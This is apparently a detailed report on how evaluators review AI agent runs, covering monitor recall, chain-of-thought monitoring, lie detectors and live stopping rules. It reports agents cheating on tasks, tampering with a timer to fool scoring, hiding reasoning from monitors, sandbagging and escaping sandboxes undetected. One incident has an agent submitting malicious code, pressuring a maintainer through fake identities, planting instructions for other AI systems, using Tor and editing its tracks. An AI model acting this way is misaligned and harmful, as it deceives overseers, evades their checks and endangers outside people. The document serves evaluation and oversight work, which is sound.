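ImpossibleBench shows a limit to the argument that reading is easier than acting. A reviewer can easily recognise that an agent downloaded a walkthrough, but it has to understand a large project to decide whether a change to it fixes a bug, and understanding the project is much of what made the task hard for the agent.

Reviewers may also be biased towards certain agents. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. In Sediqin and colleagues' main study, the judge, GPT-5.5, gave the most adverse verdicts to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same developer. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias, since a different judge might have been even stricter.

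Evaluators can avoid endlessly using models to check other models by testing the reviewer against something else. People can label a few hundred transcripts and measure how often the reviewer is wrong. Altered tests like those in ImpossibleBench can supply known bad runs, and re-running a grader often requires no model judgement. Human labels are imperfect too. The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 τ-Bench tasks, only one more than the 40 on which Kirgis and colleagues' team agreed with Sonnet 4.5.

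The objection is therefore strongest against a reviewer that nobody has tested on similar work. An evaluator who relied on the LiveCodeBench results would have expected to miss about one bad run in eight, but on SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 missed at least half.

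## What the agent's reasoning and self-reports reveal

Reading everything an agent did takes a lot of work, and an LLM reviewer may miss much of the cheating in a large software project. Evaluators could try two easier checks. They can ask the agent after the run whether it broke any rules, which adds only one message per run. Or they can read only its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act, since reasoning in plain English is often easier to follow than code. Both checks catch some cheating, but they miss too much to replace checking the agent's actions.

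### UK AISI's cheating study

UK AISI tested both methods in a July 2026 study of five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models worked on capture-the-flag tasks, each with a defined scope and rules. A run counted as cheating if the model tried to reach the goal through a shortcut that was out of scope or explicitly disallowed, even if the attempt failed. No prompt encouraged the models to cheat.

An LLM reviewer read the reasoning and actions in every run and labelled both the whole run and the individual actions. UK AISI revised the reviewer several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand.

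| Model | Runs with attempted cheating, out of 475 | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11–17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 9–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 6–11% |

The percentages come from UK AISI's charts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) report the same five figures, and each corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 475. The intervals treat runs as independent, but attempts at the same task often go wrong in the same way, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The differences among the three GPT models could easily be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is less likely to be.

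Some press reports describe the results imprecisely. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* says "nearly every model" tried to cheat, but all five did. The Next Web wrote that most models would not admit doing anything wrong. UK AISI measured how often the models described their cheating as wrong, not how many models refused to admit it.

UK AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may have missed some cheating. If it missed one case in five, for example, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 17.6%. The test of how often the reviewer misses cheating may also have been too easy, since it used cheating that people had already spotted.

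The models' cheating methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. According to The Decoder, the GPT models mostly attacked other systems or searched online, while the Claude models tended to bypass sandbox restrictions. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating rate, and thinks training methods matter a great deal.

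The rates apply only to these tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that when 22 models attempted 23 security tasks under three prompts, 37.1% of the passes under the ordinary prompt involved cheating. This figure is a share of passes, whereas UK AISI counted attempts to cheat across all runs. Cheating rates vary even more among newer models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a December test by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

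### Asking the agent afterwards

When UK AISI asked the models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. When a model did acknowledge the action, it often said the action was allowed. UK AISI suggests that some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

An honest agent can give a misleading answer to "Did you cheat?" if it interprets the rules differently from the evaluator. Answers to factual questions, such as which addresses it contacted or where it found the flag, depend less on that interpretation, and the evaluator can check them against the logs. But the agent can answer these questions falsely too. Its answers may also depend on who it thinks will read them, as Anthropic found when it told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note.

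An agent's summary of its own work is also a self-report. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 explained its solutions so convincingly that the grader's cheating flags first looked like mistakes. The model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. A reviewer who trusted the summary would have dismissed correct flags and perhaps loosened the grader's criteria. peralice calls the findings very tentative, after only a few days' work.

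In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors that an evaluator might use to identify an agent's false answers. One was a language model that read the tested model's chain of thought, one used the probabilities the tested model assigned to its words, and two used the tested model's internal activity. One of these last two was trained to work with follow-up questions.

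When Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 open models to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. The researchers then tried the detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hold hidden beliefs. The three detectors that did not read the models' reasoning did much worse, while the one that did had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly cleared, so guessing would score 0.5. The 0.82 overstates how well the reasoning-based detector works, because the researchers had already used the chain of thought to verify the models' hidden beliefs. They concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

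Even 0.82 would leave a lot of checking to do. Suppose an agent cheats in 60 of 475 runs and denies cheating in all of them, and a detector correctly classifies 82% of the lies and 82% of the honest denials. It would catch about 49 of the lies and wrongly flag about 75 honest denials. A person would have to examine the 124 flagged runs and would still miss 11 cases of cheating.

A specific confession is worth following up because it gives the reviewer something to check. The reviewer should still examine runs in which the agent denies wrongdoing.

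### Reading only the reasoning

The models in UK AISI's study often did not reason about their cheating in the chain of thought. According to The Decoder, which cites the study's charts, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87%. If each cheating run counts as one case, even a monitor that read the reasoning perfectly would miss about 24 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 60 cheating runs, and only about six of Opus 4.7's 43 would have any relevant reasoning to read.

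Missing reasoning does not imply that a model was hiding something. Opus 4.7 uses adaptive reasoning, so it decides at each step how much reasoning to write, if any. A model may need little written reasoning to run a familiar command, even a forbidden one. UK AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it did not have full access to their reasoning. Outside evaluators without that access may not be able to use this method at all.

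The true share of silent cheating may be even higher. The LLM reviewer used both reasoning and actions to find cheating, so it was probably more likely to miss cases where the reasoning gave no clue, and the calculation left out the cases it missed.

Explicit reasoning about a rule also does not reliably show whether an agent followed it. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and decided against it, while in others it went ahead anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol once questioned whether using an interface for controlling a group of machines would break the rules, then chose a different prohibited action. A search for phrases such as "against the rules" would flag both the agents that obeyed and those that did not, and reviewers could tell them apart only by checking the next tool call.

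Innocent-looking reasoning can also mislead a reviewer who looks at the actions. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem. Similarly, in ImpossibleBench, a reviewer accepted an agent's claim of backward compatibility for a code change that contradicted the task.

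### How training can make reasoning less informative

Developers have used models' written reasoning to find cheating since at least March 2025, when OpenAI published *CoT Monitoring*, which includes an example of reasoning that exposed cheating on a coding task during training. According to thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI's paper showed that models penalised enough for thoughts about cheating learn to hide their intent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) still recommended reading the reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warned that its usefulness could be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

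Google later did this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and training reinforces either change.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during training. Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

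An evaluator who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the warning signs in the solutions did, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would become 1,260 at the end. Silent shortcuts would increase from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones would fall only from 888 to about 801.

Google also examined a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The penalised run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to released models. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

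A model's reasoning may become misleading even when training does not penalise thoughts about cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced an earlier training experiment with open models and added a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. The added penalty may have kept the reasoning close to its original style while the solutions changed.

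If one version of a model has fewer suspicious thoughts in its reasoning than another, that is weak evidence that it behaves better. An evaluator comparing the two should ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning, and should measure cheating in both versions' actions.

### Are newer models harder to read?

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about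 six minutes. Looking up a published flag surely takes less thought than such a problem, so a model could plausibly decide to do it without writing anything down.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because these tests used explicit instructions, they do not show how often models do this unprompted.

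OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigated what affects models' ability to work without written reasoning and their ability to control what they write in it. Models that were better at predicting text before further training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with some changes to their architecture. Control over the reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through reasoning to become harder as models improve.

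The trend is uneven. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any current model on a benchmark created after the model's release. Evaluators therefore cannot use a model's release date to judge how informative its reasoning is, and need to test each model.

### What reasoning is good for

An agent's reasoning is most useful once a reviewer has found a suspicious action and wants to know what led to it. If the agent wrote that it thought a website was in scope, the instructions may have been ambiguous, which the evaluator can fix. If it wrote that the website was forbidden and then opened it anyway, clearer wording probably won't help much.

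Reasoning can also reveal a false belief about the environment. In Anthropic's incidents, the Claude models wrote that they assumed real companies were part of the exercise, which an evaluator could not have learned from network logs. It is still only a hypothesis that such a belief caused the action, so if the case matters, the evaluator should replay the run with different evidence, as Anthropic did, to see whether the action changes.

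Evaluators need to check an agent's actions separately from its reasoning because the actions determine whether a score is valid and whether anyone was harmed. In UK AISI's most serious case, a model working on an accidentally unsolvable task ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. A security alert exposed the attempt and would have done so even if the model had written no reasoning.

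Checking only an agent's actions also has limits. In another experiment by Taylor and colleagues, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

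Evaluators who have access to the agent's reasoning should run an LLM reviewer twice on the same transcripts, once with the reasoning and once without it. If the reviewer flags a run only when it sees the reasoning, the agent may have stated a plan that was not obvious from its commands. If the reviewer flags a run only when the reasoning is removed, the reasoning may have adequately explained the agent's actions, or it may have misled the reviewer. The second review roughly doubles the computation required, but people need to read only the runs that at least one review flags.

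## Dividing the work between people and automated checks

People are too slow to read every transcript, and automated checks make mistakes, so most evaluators run software over the whole archive and have people read a small part of it. How much people read depends on how rare the bad runs are, how often the software makes mistakes, and what the evaluator wants to find out.

### How the two methods compare

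| | Manual review | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Usually a sample | Every run on the evaluator's list |
| Speed | Often 20 to 40 minutes per run | Much faster, with many runs at once |
| Cost per run | £10 for 20 minutes, at an assumed £30 an hour | Almost nothing for a fixed rule, a few pounds for some LLM reviews |
| Consistency | Varies with the reader and with fatigue | Exact for fixed rules; LLM reviewers can change their answers |
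| Unforeseen behaviour | An attentive reader may notice it | Often missed if no criterion covers it |
| Typical errors | Overlooked steps, lack of specialist knowledge | Missed context, false alarms, trust in the agent's explanations |
| Confidentiality | Every reader sees the contents | The reviewing model's provider may receive the contents |

Good comparisons of human and automated review speed on agent transcripts are hard to find. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o reviewer with human annotators on 522 summaries of customer-support cases. GPT-4o worked about 15 times faster and did better on almost every measure of accuracy. But it had only three yes-or-no questions to answer about each summary, so it may not be as accurate on a run with thousands of steps.

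LLM review can be expensive. At the rate UK AISI paid in its study of 6,390 transcripts, scanning 10,000 runs would cost about £33,000. Prices have changed since then, but transcripts have also become longer. Kirgis and colleagues defend spending this money on review rather than on more runs or more tasks. They argue that the reviewer reads a transcript only a few times, whereas the agent processes its growing context at every step, and that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs.

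Automated labels can be very accurate for simple behaviours. Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner chose the right label out of four for 99% of 400 transcripts. Unforeseen behaviour is much harder to detect automatically. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) measured an automated pass-or-fail check against people's reading of test conversations with their company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The check caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 confirmed defects in another.

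The language model behind the check had flagged many of the faults. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about errors in the customer's basket or in confirming the order. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The study is therefore weak evidence about what language models can detect, but it illustrates how a correct warning can fail to reach the people in a company who need it.

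Confidentiality affects both human and automated review. CAISI notes that commercial secrecy or a private benchmark can prevent evaluators from sharing transcripts. Outside reviewers may need a formal agreement, such as the one under which Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and allowed its employees to discuss confidential information. An evaluator using an LLM reviewer could send transcripts of one developer's unreleased model to a competitor. The evaluator can avoid this by running an open-weight reviewer on its own machines, but it then has to test whether that model is good enough.

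### A worked example with 10,000 runs

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 runs and makes these assumptions:

- 30 of the runs are bad.
- A person needs 20 minutes to read a run and always recognises a bad one.
- A monitor has 90% recall, so it flags 27 of the 30 bad runs.
- Its false-positive rate is 2%, so it also flags about 199 of the 9,970 acceptable runs.

| Method | Runs read | Reading time | Bad runs found |
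|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 10,000 | 3,333 hours | 30 |
| Read a random 5% | 500 | 167 hours | 1.5 on average |
| Read what the monitor flags | 226 | 75 hours | 27 |

The random sample has about a 21% chance of containing no bad runs, since each of the 30 bad runs has a 95% chance of being left out and 0.95³⁰ is about 0.21. The monitor catches 27 of the 30, and reviewing its flags takes less than half the reading time. Its precision is only 12% (27 out of 226) because acceptable runs outnumber bad ones by more than 300 to one.

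Measured error rates can be worse than the assumed ones. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of cheating runs and 78% of runs with signs of sandbagging. A monitor with 87% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 525 of the 10,000 runs, including 26 bad ones. Reading the flagged runs would take 175 hours, slightly longer than reading the random sample, but would find about 17 times as many bad runs.

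### Measuring what the monitor misses

In the example, the monitor misses three bad runs among the 9,774 it did not flag. An evaluator who reads 300 of these at random spends 100 hours and has only about a 9% chance of finding any of the three. If the evaluator finds none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the monitor missed at most about 96 bad runs. If it had missed that many, its recall would be 22%.

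The evaluator therefore has to estimate the monitor's recall on known bad runs, such as those from altered tasks or from agents instructed to misbehave. These should include runs that people found without the monitor's help, because a monitor can miss cheating that looks obvious to a person. In one METR example, an agent that had to speed up some code changed the clock so that the scoring script measured a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a cheating score of zero and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

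High recall on known examples shows only that a check can catch similar behaviour. METR considers many of its prompted examples of sandbagging too obvious to represent a capable agent that is trying to hide it. When AISI tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, neither automated transcript analysis nor random manual review worked, because the models gave no obvious hints, so adding more readers would not have helped. A scan that flags nothing also doesn't prove that an agent behaved well, since outside testers found ways for OpenAI's agents to get past the company's monitor, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI’s agents could slip past its monitor*.

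### Adding a second reviewer

A second monitor can remove many false alarms if people read only the runs that both monitors flag. How many it removes depends on whether the monitors make the same mistakes. Let *r* be each monitor's recall, *f* its false-positive rate and φ the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The chance that both flag a run is:

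- r² + φr(1 − r) for a bad run
- f² + φf(1 − f) for an acceptable run

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured such correlations for nine models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of short texts relate, and the study scored their answers against the majority answer of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39. The table applies that figure to two monitors with the error rates assumed above.

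| People read a run if | Error correlation | Flags | Bad runs flagged | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only monitor flags it | None | 226 | 27 | 12% | 75 hours |
| Both monitors flag it | 0 | 28 | 24 | 86% | 9 hours |
| Both monitors flag it | 0.39 | 106 | 25 | 24% | 35 hours |
| Either monitor flags it | 0 | 425 | 30 | 7% | 142 hours |
| Either monitor flags it | 0.39 | 347 | 29 | 8% | 116 hours |

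If the two monitors' errors were unrelated, adding the second would raise precision from 12% to 86%. At a correlation of 0.39, precision reaches only 24%, because the monitors flag many of the same acceptable runs. The evaluator still saves 40 hours of reading but misses about two more runs. The correlation for agent transcripts could be higher or lower than Kohli's figure, so evaluators should measure it on their own labelled runs.

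Each additional monitor helps less than the one before. Kohli calculates that a panel of *k* models is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. The nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 votes, and adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, barely above the 71.8% of its best member.

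The choice of second reviewer therefore matters more than the number of reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or architecture, and also when they are individually accurate, so picking another developer's best model gives only limited help.

Giving the second reviewer different evidence may help more. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, in which Mythos 5 described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A second model that read the same reasoning could easily have made the same mistake.

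Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor worse. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor flagged the problem only because the model had written that it was causing harm. A rule that checks network logs doesn't depend on the agent's explanations, so it complements an LLM reviewer well.

### Choosing a threshold

Many LLM reviewers give each run a score, and the evaluator decides how high the score must be before a person looks at the run. CAISI set this threshold at 5 out of 10. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but raises more false alarms, so Dubois and colleagues advise choosing it according to how many missed bad runs and false alarms the evaluator can tolerate. The table compares the monitor from the example with a stricter and a looser setting. The error rates for all three are assumptions.

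| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags | Bad runs flagged | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.2% | 41 | 21 | 14 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 226 | 27 | 75 hours |
| Loose | 97% | 10% | 1,026 | 29 | 342 hours |

Moving from the strict to the middle setting adds about 10 hours of reading for each additional bad run found, and moving from the middle to the loose setting adds about 127 hours for each. An evaluator should keep lowering the threshold as long as finding the next bad run is worth the reading time.

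If a bad run means that an agent may have broken into a stranger's computer, spending 127 hours on review is reasonable, because the victim may not know and may still be exposed. A search for rare harm should therefore accept many false alarms. If a bad run means only that an agent cheated on a task, the strict setting may be enough, because the nine runs it misses could inflate the pass rate by at most 0.09 percentage points.

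The threshold gives less control if the scores cluster at the extremes. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10, so moving the threshold from 5 to 3 would change very little. The evaluator then has to broaden the criteria or add another monitor to catch more.

### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

The share of runs that a monitor flags is a poor estimate of the share that are bad. In the example, the monitor flags 2.26% of runs but only 0.3% are bad. The standard correction, set out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), uses both error rates:

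true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This gives (0.0226 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.3%, which is correct. However, when bad runs are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate changes the result a lot. If the evaluator used 1.5% instead of 2%, the formula would give 86 bad runs, and at 2.3% it would give a negative number. Measuring a 2% rate to within 0.3 percentage points takes more than 8,000 acceptable runs, which is most of the archive.

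For rare behaviour, it is better to have people read every flag. Once they have confirmed 27 bad runs, the evaluator can divide by the automated check's recall of 90% to estimate that there were 30 in total. The false-positive rate no longer matters, but if the evaluator knows only that recall is between 70% and 97%, the estimate ranges from 28 to 39.

The formula works much better for common behaviour, where there may be too many flags to read. If 20% of runs were bad, the same mistakes about the false-positive rate would move the estimate only to between 19.7% and 20.5%. But no correction works when a monitor flags nothing, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a flag rate of zero gives no information about the true rate. This is how their check could report no failures in conversations full of defects.

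Comparisons between agents need extra care because a monitor may judge one agent more accurately than another. Suppose two agents each have 30 bad runs in 10,000, and the monitor catches 27 of each agent's bad runs. If its false-positive rate is 1% for the first agent and 3% for the second, it will flag about 127 of the first agent's runs and 326 of the second's, making the second look more than twice as bad.

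Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that when language models graded exam answers, their accuracy could differ greatly depending on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler rated each grader with Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Evaluators should therefore label some runs from every agent they compare.

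### When one method is enough

Manual review alone is usually sufficient for a small evaluation. Testing a monitor on 200 bad and 200 acceptable runs requires about 133 hours of labelling, at 20 minutes per run. Reading every run in an archive of up to about 400 takes no longer and avoids the monitor's errors. People can also review a pilot without automated checks, since the aim is to find broken tasks or unclear rules, and those problems tend to show up in many runs.

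Automation is necessary when the archive is large and the behaviour is rare, or when someone has to stop a run before it does damage. It can work with little human checking if a fixed rule can decide the question, such as whether a tool returned an error. CAISI suggests that evaluators could have an automated judge mark runs as failures if agents often break the rules, and that people find and discard violations after the evaluation if they are rare. An automatic penalty is harder to justify if the judge has 12% precision, because most of the runs it failed would be acceptable.

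### A combined workflow

For the archive of 10,000 runs, the two methods could fit together as follows:

1. **Explore.** People read about 50 runs, with passes and failures from many tasks, and write the criteria. This takes 17 hours.
2. **Test.** People label 400 runs, half of them known bad, without seeing the monitor's answers. The evaluator uses these to measure both error rates and choose a threshold. This takes 133 hours, or less if labels from earlier evaluations still apply.
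3. **Scan.** Fixed rules check the infrastructure logs of every run, and an LLM reviewer checks every transcript.
4. **Read the flags.** People read the 226 runs that the LLM reviewer flags, plus any others that the fixed rules pick out. The first group takes 75 hours.
5. **Sample the rest.** People read 100 random runs that nothing flagged, which takes 33 hours.
6. **Repeat.** If people find a new kind of bad behaviour, they add it to the criteria, test the monitor again and rescan the whole archive.

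The listed reading comes to about 258 hours, or 8% of the time needed to read everything. The evaluator can save computing costs by using a cheap rule to choose which transcripts the LLM reviewer reads, as Anthropic did in its wider search for incidents. But if the rule misses a bad run, the LLM reviewer won't read it.

The sample in step 5 is too small to find the three missed runs, but it can reveal a common problem that nobody thought to look for. A sample of 100 will usually include at least one example of any behaviour that occurs in 3% or more of the unflagged runs. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the defects recurred across many conversations, so reading even a small sample would probably have shown that the automated check was not working.

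### Cases that always go to a person

Some runs need a human decision whatever score the monitor gives them:

- **Possible contact with real people or outside systems.** AISI's July 2026 incident came to light when its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and the institute then had to investigate what the agents had done.
- **Attempts to reach the grader, the logs or the monitor.** If one of these succeeds, the automated results may themselves be wrong.
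- **Disagreements between checks.** A network alert on a run that the LLM reviewer cleared could be a harmless download or a serious miss.
- **Behaviour outside the written categories.** Nobody has tested the monitor on it.
- **Flags that would change a published result.** UK AISI already reads transcripts by hand before publication for this reason.

A second person should check the most serious findings, because reviewers raise false alarms too. In the final stage of Zhang and colleagues' largest review, a sceptical reviewer tried to refute each finding, and only 85 of the 147 suspected problems remained.

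## Monitoring a run live and deciding when to stop it

A live monitor checks an agent's actions as they happen, or just before they take effect, so a person or a program can still intervene. Reviewing transcripts after a run comes too late to protect anyone the agent has attacked. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

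Agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked outsiders during evaluations in 2026, and none of the three organizations had a live monitor built for those evaluations. Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Five ways to respond to a flag

The evaluator has to decide in advance what happens when a monitor flags an action. More forceful responses prevent more harm but also interfere more with the measurement.

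| Response | Delay | Cost of a false alarm | Effect on the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the flag | Hours to months, until somebody reads it | A few minutes of reading | None |
| Alert a person | Minutes to hours, while the agent keeps working | An interruption, perhaps at night | None unless the person steps in |
| Pause for a person | The agent stops at once and waits for a decision | Staff time and idle machines | Small, if all time limits stop too |
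| Block the action | Usually seconds, before the action takes effect | The agent loses a legitimate step | The rest of the run may take a different course |
| End the run | Seconds if automatic | The evaluator loses the run | Nobody learns what the agent would have done next |

If an agent cheats in a sealed environment, recording it is enough, because the evaluator can discard the run later and may learn more by letting it finish. The evaluator can pause the run when an action is ambiguous, but a pause can break a task with a deadline. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the target machine shut down after 24 hours, so a long pause could have made the task impossible. The harness should therefore pause the target machine and the time budget along with the agent.

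Blocking a single action lets the run continue, but the agent may look for another route. It may also infer from the block that it is being watched and behave more carefully afterwards. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, Anthropic's new monitor for its internal security evaluations blocks the tool call before it runs, but it also ends the task and alerts a person.

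Stopping runs early makes the score less certain. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 50 and has 10 runs stopped, its pass rate without the monitor could have been anywhere from 40% to 50%. An evaluator could recover some of this information by saving a copy of the sandbox when the run stops, then continuing the run in a sealed environment with simulated versions of the outside services. This puts nobody outside at risk, though the agent may notice the change.

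False alarms also accumulate over a long run. If a monitor checks 1,000 actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable ones, an acceptable run has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of at least one false alarm. Stopping at the first flag would therefore end most acceptable runs. To limit this to 2% of acceptable runs, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 50,000 actions. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster in certain runs, so fewer runs would be affected, but the error rate per action would still have to be very low.

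A live monitor also has less information than a later reviewer, because the agent's next actions haven't happened yet. Scanning a neighbouring machine could be part of an assigned security task or the start of an attack on someone else's system. Automatic stops therefore work best for events that need little interpretation, such as a connection to an address outside the approved list. Evaluators can test a new monitor by first having it flag events without stopping runs, then counting how many acceptable runs it would have stopped.

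### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, with an existing one. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI later found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

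The activity began on 25 July. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

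The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It planted instructions where it reasoned other AI systems might read them. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these messages and used what it had left behind.

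On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious submission. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

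The response was quick, but detection depended partly on luck. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so an agent that reached GitHub over an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert.

The attack failed because a maintainer refused the code. A member of the public also suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful.

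AISI attributed the behaviour to persistent agents, a hard task and open internet access. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to believe that no solution existed within the task's scope, although other agents went out of scope even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to limit their internet use or to avoid deceiving people, because the need for such rules had not been clear to AISI for models with alignment training. Its security team detected the traffic only afterwards, with tools not designed to monitor evaluations.

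The incident consisted of a few events under unusual conditions, so AISI could not estimate how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere. It also could not tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

AISI then looked for earlier cases it might have missed. It scanned about 40,000 old transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This makes sense after such an incident, because AISI could have failed to notice an earlier agent that behaved badly without using Tor.

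### The October follow-ups

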